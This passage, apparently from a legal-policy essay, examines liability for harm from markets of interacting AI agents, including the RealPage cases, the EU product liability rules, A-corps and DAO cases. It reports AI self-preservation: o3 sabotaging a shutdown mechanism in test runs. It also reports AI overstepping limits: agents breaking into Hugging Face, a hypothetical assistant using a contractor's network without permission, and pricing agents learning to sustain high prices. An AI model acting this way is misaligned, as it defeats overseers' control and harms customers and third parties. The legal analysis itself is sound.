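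A complete log would not solve the problem either, because the conduct would still be legal even if the log recorded exactly how it led to the high price. The notes that Fish and colleagues collected include advice to protect profit margins by not constantly undercutting a competitor. A human manager could lawfully write the same thing in a diary.

Prosecutors still expect firms to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning applies to firms whose programs carry out an agreement, or that use a program to hide one, but it doesn't turn independent pricing into an agreement.

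### The RealPage litigation

The most important case so far involved RealPage, a Texas company that sells many landlords the same software for recommending rents. In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and managers. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025.

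According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The government alleged that landlords had made two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share this data and another, by adopting the software, to align how they set rents. It also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software had this purpose. The government said that rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage hosted.

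In these allegations, the government could point to contracts with a common supplier, a flow of confidential data and people who allegedly knew what the data was for. It would have none of these in a case against North and South. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords had used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three metropolitan areas, WSOC-TV reported.

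Even with such facts, courts have disagreed about how to judge shared pricing software. Some treat it like ordinary price fixing, which is illegal even if no one proves it harmed competition. Others weigh its effects case by case. The law firm Davis Polk notes that much has depended on whether the software used competitors' information. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential data.

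The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. The Justice Department distinguishes between running the software, when it recommends a rent for a particular building, and training the models behind it. The main terms are:

- **Running the software:** RealPage may not use competing landlords' confidential data, with narrow exceptions. For example, a building with less than two years of records may borrow data from a building in a different metropolitan area.
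- **Training:** confidential data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a current lease.
- **Geography:** the existing models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state, so they can't learn how to price a particular city.
- **Features:** landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent. Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set it individually.
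- **Supervision:** a monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government may extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage pays no financial penalty and admits no wrongdoing under its antitrust settlement with the Department of Justice (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). The American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for its customers (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). The question is serious because programs that follow the same rules can move rents together even if each uses only its own landlord's records and public information. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The government replied that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*,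 2026), and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

The renters' separate case ended in settlements totaling $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The fund is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had broken the law. The litigation has changed how RealPage works and compensated renters, but it has not established when using a shared algorithm amounts to an agreement.

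Some cases continue and may produce an answer. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states oppose RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ended their claims. In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date.

### New state laws on shared pricing algorithms

State legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the term means an algorithm that has at least two users and relies on competitors' data to set prices or other terms. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law covers public as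 well as confidential data but does not affect firms that use their own software, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). A companion law raised penalties, and the law firm Paul Weiss notes that California also made such claims harder to dismiss at the start of a case.

According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the California bill probably adds little, because a claimant must still show either a conspiracy or coercion. The ban on coercion is the more significant change, because it lets a court act when one firm pressures another, without proof that competitors agreed on anything.

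Other states have focused on housing. New York passed an amendment restricting rent-setting software that coordinates among landlords (Skadden, *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, 2026). New Jersey followed in 2026 with the FAIR Act, which targets landlords who use shared rental data and pricing software to coordinate rents (WHYY, *New Jersey takes aim at rent-setting algorithms used by landlords*).

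| Rule | What it targets | Does it cover two separate programs that learn to keep prices high? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Agreements that restrain trade | No |
| RealPage settlement | One supplier's data and features | No |
| California's Assembly Bill 325 | Shared algorithms combined with conspiracy or coercion | Probably not |
| New York and New Jersey rental laws | Software that coordinates landlords' rents | Probably not |

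California's definition leaves unclear whether pricing agents built on the same language model share a common algorithm. If North and South both build their agents on one commercial model and give it each other's prices, a court might treat them as two users of a common algorithm that relies on competitors' data. It could also decide that the model is only a general tool and that each firm's agent is its own algorithm. Even on the wider reading, the claimant would need to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

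### Regulating tools, data and outcomes instead of intent

These laws and settlements shift attention from what the firms intended to what an inspector can check, such as how many competitors use a tool and whose data it contains. This is a considerable advantage in agent markets, because nobody has to decide whether a program agreed to something or whether its owner knew what it would learn. But such rules apply only where firms share a tool or data, so they don't cover competitors with separate programs.

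A law that covered those programs would have to judge outcomes, for example by comparing prices with an estimate of the competitive level. Such a test condemns innocent firms whenever prices are high for another reason, such as rising costs or a surge in demand. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 markets and programs are colluding in 100 of them. A test that detects 90% of the colluding markets and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 will flag 90 guilty markets and 90 innocent ones, so half the accusations will be false even though the test is fairly accurate.

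Rules about tools and data can also prevent pricing software from doing useful work. In *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023), a study of American apartment buildings, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with the software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, which helps to fill empty flats. They also found signs that rents rose across a local market as more buildings adopted the software. A complete ban would end both effects. In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026), Terziev and Gulker object that vague laws that differ between states leave software companies and their customers unsure what is legal. A cautious landlord might therefore give up harmless software.

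How much error is acceptable should depend on the consequences of finding fault. Sending someone to prison because a program kept prices high would be unjust if nobody could have known it would do so. Requiring a firm to change its program is much less severe, so regulators could reasonably do it on weaker evidence. They could ask North to show how its agent responds when a competitor cuts its price, and order a change if the agent reliably starts a price war and then returns to $2.

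Market operators could act earlier, because they decide what each seller's agent can see. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that a detailed record of competitors' past prices can help agents keep prices high, although buyers also need to compare prices. Researchers have begun to test market rules meant to prevent collusion, for example in *Institutional AI* (2026). An operator that takes a percentage of every sale may have little reason to adopt such rules. North and South together take in $120 a week whether they charge $2 or $1.50, so the operator's commission is the same, even though the two sellers do 20 fewer jobs at $2.

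## Choosing who pays for the harm

The customers of North and South pay too much even if neither firm broke a rule, and the newsletter's readers lost $10 million although all four components worked as specified. A court or legislature can still make somebody pay, to compensate the people who lost money or to give somebody a reason to prevent the next loss. It may need to charge different parties for these two aims. For example, the only firm able to fix a faulty component may have no money to compensate anyone.

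### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge each loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Under the Learned Hand formula, a court has to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost, but if the cheapest cost avoider must pay for every loss, whether or not it was at fault, it has a reason to work that out itself.

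An agent market offers at least five candidates:

| Candidate | What it could do about withdrawn filings | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a component | Program the component to mark or reject them | Doesn't know which other components will use its output |
| Deployer of a component | Keep the component away from jobs it handles badly | May be renting software it can't inspect |
| Orchestrator's owner | Compare the suppliers' specifications, or buy a check | Sees only what the suppliers choose to publish |
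| Market operator | Add a column to the table and make everyone use it | Knows little about any particular job |
| User | Look up the manufacturer's latest accounts | Paid $500 to avoid doing this |

The cheapest cost avoider can change as the market grows. Suppose A's owner can buy a reliable check for $20 per report. An equally reliable column in the table would cost $70,000 once, with $40,000 falling on the operator and $10,000 on each of the three suppliers that must adapt their components. A's owner is the cheapest cost avoider if the market produces fewer than 3,500 reports, because the checks would cost less in total than the column. Above that number the column is cheaper, so the operator becomes the cheapest cost avoider.

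Courts will sometimes choose the wrong party. Calabresi advised that, when in doubt, they should charge whoever can most easily pay someone else to prevent the harm. If a court wrongly charges A's owner, that firm can pay the operator to add the column, or it can stop hiring suppliers that ignore the column. If the court leaves the loss with the readers, thousands of strangers would have to find one another and negotiate with firms they have never heard of.

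Emergent behaviour is harder because people can't price precautions against failures they haven't seen. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that courts should ask who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. In a new agent market, this is probably the operator, because it can see failed jobs across the whole market, while each owner sees only its own.

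### Why firms that share the bill may all do nothing

A court could divide the loss among all the firms that contributed to it, instead of making one party pay for all of it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains the main weakness of this approach.

Suppose the four firms together cause an expected $10 million of harm a year. Each firm can spend $1 million on precautions that reduce the expected harm by $2 million, and nobody else can observe whether it has done so. If all four act, the expected harm falls to $2 million and the precautions cost $4 million, for a total of $6 million instead of $10 million.

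If four firms share every loss equally, a firm that spends $1 million on precautions that cut the loss by $2 million saves itself only $0.5 million, so none of them acts. Unequal shares don't solve the problem, because a firm breaks even on its precautions only if it bears at least half of the loss, and four firms can't each bear half. Shapley shares fail for the same reason, since they also add up to exactly the loss.

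Holmström proved a general version of this result. When nobody can observe individual effort and team members each decide alone, no way of dividing the exact total among them will lead them all to choose the level of effort that is best for the group.

If each firm is charged for the full harm, all four take precautions, because a firm that spends $1 million saves $2 million. But a court that applied this rule to a $10 million loss would collect $40 million. Even with every precaution in place, the firms would pay an expected $8 million a year for $2 million of harm, and someone would have to receive the extra $6 million. If the readers received it, they would profit from false reports and might look for losses to claim. If each firm got back three quarters of whatever it had paid, the incentive to take precautions would disappear.

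Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider who keeps the difference. The market operator could collect the payments, compensate the readers and give every firm $1.5 million a year, whatever happened. Each firm would expect to pay $2 million in liability and $1 million for precautions, so after receiving the $1.5 million, its net cost would be $1.5 million, a quarter of the $6 million total.

But the operator would then profit from harm. If one firm stopped taking precautions, the expected harm would rise by $2 million and the four firms would pay $8 million more in total. The readers would get $2 million of that and the operator would keep $6 million. The careless firm would lose only $1 million overall, so the operator could pay it $2 million to be careless and both would gain. The economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out this kind of danger in 1984. It would be safer for the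 money to go to a public fund with no influence over the market.

Where possible, it is better to make the precautions visible. If reliable records show which firms ran their checks, a court can make only the other firms pay, and it no longer needs to collect more than the loss. Common ownership would also help, because one company that owned all four components would save $2 million for each $1 million it spent on precautions.

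### Firms with too little to lose

Large penalties work only on firms that can pay them. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a firm with $0.5 million in assets can spend $100,000 to cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $400,000, four times its cost. But the firm can never pay more than $0.5 million, so it saves itself only 4% of that amount, or $20,000. It therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution, and larger damages would not change this. The firm would need about $2.5 million in assets to break even on the precaution.

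The same limit lets harmful businesses keep operating. Without the precaution, the firm causes an expected loss of $500,000 and expects to pay only $25,000 of it. If it earns $100,000 before paying any damages, it expects a profit while leaving other people with $475,000 of expected losses.

Agent markets are especially vulnerable to this problem because a component can be little more than a rented language model and a page of instructions. A wealthy company could also put each of its risky components into a separate subsidiary with almost no assets. Companies may have done something similar with older hazards. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

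Bonds or compulsory insurance could set money aside before any harm occurs. Otherwise, a court that wants to compensate the victims has to find a defendant with more money.

### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which may then seek contributions from the others. Suppose all four firms are liable for equal shares of the $10 million. A's owner has $6 million in assets and each of the three suppliers has $0.5 million. If each firm owed only its own share, A's owner would pay $2.5 million and the suppliers would pay everything they had, so the readers would recover $4 million. Under joint and several liability, the readers could also collect the owner's remaining $3.5 million, for a total of $7.5 million.

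This rule makes A's owner bear the risk that its suppliers can't pay. That gives the owner a good reason to check their finances before hiring them, which the readers could never have done. It does little to make the suppliers more careful, though, because they still can't lose more than $0.5 million each. If all the firms are solvent and contribute their shares, their payments again equal the loss, so Holmström's problem returns.

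Many American states have limited joint and several liability because it can ruin a wealthy defendant that played a small part. The rule also applies only to parties that are already liable. If none of the four firms was careless and no strict liability applies, the readers cannot collect from anyone.

### Market-share liability

Sometimes the victim can't tell which firm supplied the harmful product. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant with her to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial part of the supply. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

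This rule would help if the log in the newsletter case showed only that A had bought a search from one of twenty firms, all of which listed the oldest filing first. Suppose the court set the search firm's part of the loss at $2.5 million. A company with 30% of search sales would pay $750,000, whether or not it had done this search. The rule has no use in the original case, where the records identify all four firms and their components do different jobs.

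Over many cases, each search firm would pay for roughly the harm it had caused, as long as the services were equally risky. A firm that improved its service would have a useful incentive to keep good logs, because it would need them to show that it could no longer have made the error. But most components differ from one another more than DES pills did, and courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to products that vary between makers.

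### Strict liability for the market operator

A legislature could make the operator of a market of AI systems pay for any harm that comes out of it, regardless of fault. People who were harmed would have one defendant and would not need to prove which component had failed. International conventions similarly make the operator of a nuclear power plant liable for an accident there, even if another company's part caused it.

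The operator could pass the cost on through its fees. If one report in 100,000 causes a $10 million loss, the operator would need an extra $100 per report, so a $500 report would cost $600. Customers would then pay for the expected harm to outsiders. The operator would also have a reason to make its rules safer and charge dangerous suppliers more.

This is probably the best single rule for an operated market, provided the operator has enough money. But a cautious operator might exclude new suppliers with no record, or replace outside components with its own. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the related concern that AI developers might respond to strict liability by moving into their customers' businesses, and adds that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI. The rule also doesn't work in an open market, because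 there is no operator to hold liable.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the original date of 9 December would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed the date.

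The directive covers physical injury more fully than financial loss, so a different example shows its component rules better. Suppose A is an app that controls home boilers. It hires B for weather forecasts, C to read the boiler's manual and D to calculate the water pressure. Each component works as specified, but together they set the pressure too high, and the boiler bursts and injures the householder. The main rules are:

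- **The finished product:** A's owner sells the app under its own name, so it counts as the manufacturer. It is liable if the app is defective, including when the defect comes from a component that it allowed to connect.
- **The components:** the maker of a defective component is liable as well. It escapes if the product's defect came from the design of the whole product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it.
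- **Combinations:** a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it.
- **Several defendants:** the householder can claim the whole loss from any liable firm. That firm may then claim against the others, unless it has agreed by contract not to pursue a small software supplier.

For harm of this kind, the directive largely solves the four-firm problem. A dangerous combination can be a defect in A's product even if no component is defective by itself. A's owner then pays. This makes sense because the owner designed the app that chose the combination.

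The householder's claim is also easier to prove. A court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the firm refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the householder may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The firm can then try to disprove the defect or the link.

It is unclear how fully the directive covers agent markets. It extends to components connected "within the manufacturer's control", which includes connections the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A's owner arguably consents when it builds an app that hires suppliers by itself, but courts have not yet decided whether such general consent is enough. A firm can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which may often be true of emergent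 behaviour. The directive lets countries remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

Market operators face much less risk of liability. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists liability for online platforms among the main changes, but a platform is liable only if consumers can buy from traders on it and it has given them reason to think that it, or a trader under its control, was the supplier. Even then, it can generally avoid paying by naming a responsible firm in the European Union within a month. An agent market where businesses trade with one another would usually fall outside this rule.

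The newsletter's readers would get nothing from the directive, because it does not cover money lost on shares alone. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, along with the financial consequences of these harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this limit for companies that sell AI agents.

False information raises another difficulty. In 2021 the European Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a severe skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such.

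National governments must turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws and five with no known public progress. Germany's new law takes effect on time, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Because a directive binds governments, not private firms, an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law for now.

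### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. National law would have determined which losses counted, so in some countries the directive might have helped people with purely financial losses.

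The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to a wider effort to simplify European law. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the reluctance of national governments.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, disagrees, arguing that its fines can punish a company but don't compensate victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation.

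Benifei is right about fines, but reviving the old proposal would not have helped the newsletter's readers. Better access to evidence helps when a careless firm is hiding its records, but the four firms could open all their records and still show that each had followed its specification.

### California's AB 316 and the American debate

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

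In the newsletter case, C's owner could not argue in a Californian court that C had acted on its own initiative. But the law explicitly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, so C's owner could still argue that D's rule for duplicates caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the combination, or that A's owner should have bought a check.

The readers would also face an older obstacle, because American courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the accounts of an insolvent company, and a lender relied on them. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, because a single mistake could then expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. Readers of a newsletter that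 repeats somebody else's report are even further removed from the report's source than the lender was from the accountants.

*Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect American claims to rely on agency law, product liability and negligence, contracts, and new statutes. One court has let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. A supplier can therefore be sued directly, alongside its customer. Contracts between companies can divide the cost among them, but they don't bind injured consumers. The lawyers say cases involving chains of agents from several suppliers have not fully arrived yet.

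Congress is mostly debating more dramatic failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy later introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government will not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

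In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for advanced AI. American courts already impose it for a few activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and Porcaro argues that advanced AI also creates some risk that nobody can fully remove. The argument is reasonable for a model that can break into other companies' computers, but it would be hard to extend to a component that copies figures from a table, however much harm its mistakes cause.

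*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a broader scheme proposed by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. They compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, sorting them by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them. A harmless chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a self-driving car is like a pit bull whose owner needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are like foxes. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which medieval authorities tried to eliminate.

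The scheme helps separate an operated market from an open one, but it can mislead regulators who classify components one at a time. All four components in the newsletter case would count as Pomeranians. Only their combination was dangerous, and it had no owner, so a regulator would have to classify the market as well as its components.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the largest remaining gaps in the liability of model developers. If many components in a market share one model, that model's developer may be the cheapest cost avoider, because it could fix the model once for everybody.

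### When the loss falls on the nearest human

A loss stays with the person it first hit unless the law moves it to someone else. People may also blame whichever human was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots received much of the blame, though they suddenly had to fly a plane whose automation had left them with little practice for such a situation.

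Experiments give some support to this warning. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, people blamed the machine less.

Legal outcomes have been mixed. In the Uber case, only the safety driver faced charges. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, who had reached for a dropped phone, and 33% to Tesla. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The driver had been careless, so the larger share is not clear evidence of unfair blame. But the verdict does show that a human's carelessness no longer reliably protects the manufacturer from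 liability.

Companies can also shift the cost to customers through their terms of service. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, ActuIA reports. The bank has a fair argument, because customers can easily keep their passwords private. But they are much less able to judge what an agent will do once it trades with other agents.

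In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that the loss of responsibility when AI is used is avoidable, because it results from how people design the technology and the organisation around it. They advise government agencies to keep clear lines of human accountability and to make sure that people who work with an AI system can check whether it is functioning correctly.

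The four firms could easily ignore that advice. Suppose A's owner employs somebody to approve every report before it goes out. A person who approves 400 reports in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to look through a manufacturer's filings. The employee can't easily prevent the error and could never pay $10 million. A's owner could reasonably blame the employee for missing the withdrawn filing only if it had provided the original filings and enough time to read them.

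## Making the collective itself answerable

The components that produced the false financial report can't pay for the harm, because they own nothing. In the interview by Franklin and Rachman, Christian List points out that a company can lose its assets even when none of its employees is liable, and that this closes some responsibility gaps. List then asks what the equivalent sanction would be for an AI system. The two main answers are for a legislature to let the collective own property that a court could seize, or for somebody to require its members to put up money before they act.

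### Why AI systems are hard to count

A court has to know where a collective begins and ends before it can take anything from it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

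Counting models gives a handful of suspects, counting running copies gives dozens, and grouping the copies by shared goals might give only one. But nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from the numbers inside its model. The answer can also change over time, because an agent that runs for years may have its model, instructions and memory replaced one after another.

The choice of which unit to sanction affects whether the sanction works. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that shutting down one copy may do little to threaten a system that has thousands.

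### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to know. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to the human or firm behind it. Thick identity picks out a lasting unit that has fairly consistent goals and that a court can sanction in its own right.

Thin identity is not a problem in the newsletter case, because everyone knows who owns the four components. In other cases the owner may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what the agent would do. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. A law that could punish only Walmart would miss the person who knew of the plan and could easily have stopped it.

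They use imaginary twins to show why the unit held accountable has to match the goals. Suppose Anna is punished whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. The same is true of two AI agents, except that a court can't easily tell which kind of pair it has.

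### A company run by AI systems

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would record its owners, which provides thin identity. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as letting one inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. Any act under a valid key would count as the company's own, so the company could not argue in its defense that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions.

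Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's ownership of property. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. If it had to pay damages, its managers would have less to work with, so they would have a reason to give wide powers only to agents that share their goals, and to watch the rest. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. A court would deal only with the company, so it would never have to count the agents inside.

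Like Baum's Hayek machine, this scheme relies on bankruptcy to remove what works badly, and outsiders may bear many of the losses before that happens. The evidence for it is also thin. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models change their behaviour when legal penalties change. This is some evidence that penalties can influence a model, but it doesn't show that a company full of models would stay coherent for years.

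An A-corp suits one owner's team of agents better than it suits a market. The four firms would probably form four A-corps, each with assets at stake, but the combination that produced the false report would still own nothing. The firms could set up a fifth company to sell the reports and give it enough money to pay for mistakes, but they have no reason to do so unless a law or a customer requires it.

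Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough. They would eventually require AI agents to use a registered A-corp for significant public actions, and require businesses to check an agent's credentials much as banks check their customers.

### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO: courts find somebody to sue

The nearest existing test of these ideas is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members run it through software rules and online votes. The software usually runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Members get votes by holding digital tokens.

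According to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, an ordinary company, bZeroX, ran trading software on a blockchain from 2019 to 2021, and then Ooki DAO took over. In 2022 the American futures regulator sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office, so the regulator delivered the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* reports that outside groups filed arguments in the dispute over this method, but that the court accepted it.

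Ooki DAO never appeared in court and lost by default in June 2023. Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) explains that the statute applied to any "person", including associations, and that the court agreed the DAO was an unincorporated association under Californian law. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The court also ordered the DAO and its web hosts to shut down the website. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) notes that the shutdown may have been the only way to give the ban any effect.

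The CFTC (2023) says that, in a separate order, it also found the founders liable as members for debts arising from the DAO's violations. The case is a weak precedent in one respect, because the DAO itself never put up a defence.

Lido DAO pools its users' cryptocurrency, earns rewards with it and keeps a share of them. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. Lido's investors fought the suit. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether Lido could be sued. Dolphin, a company that appeared in the case to argue Lido's side, said Lido was only a set of programs that ran without human management.

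The judge rejected that argument, because Samuels had described an organisation that made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Under Californian law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never intended to, and each partner can be liable for all of its debts. The judge let the claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had said that it bought tokens but not that it took part in decisions. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* mentions a similar ruling from 2023 about another group, bZx DAO.

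The Lido ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Samuels's factual claims were true. It also left open whether the partners were only the founders or everyone who had ever voted. That uncertainty gives small investors a reason not to vote, even for a safety measure, because voting may increase their risk of liability.

### Tornado Cash: code that nobody owned

Tornado Cash is a set of programs for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. Many users deposit equal amounts in a pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, so outsiders can't match deposits with withdrawals. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred dealings with it.

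The developers had given up control of the pools in 2020, when they made at least twenty of the programs permanently unchangeable in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not block these programs. The statute covered "property", which has to be something a person can own, and nobody could alter the pools, remove them or keep anyone out. The pools had kept working throughout the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

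Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling left prosecutors' powers over the people involved largely untouched, and Willkie (2025) reports a guilty verdict against a co-founder in August 2025.

| Case | What people could still control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ooki DAO | A website and a trading business | The court treated the DAO as a "person" and penalised it |
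| Lido DAO | Votes, a treasury and more than 70 staff | The claim went ahead against the DAO and three investors |
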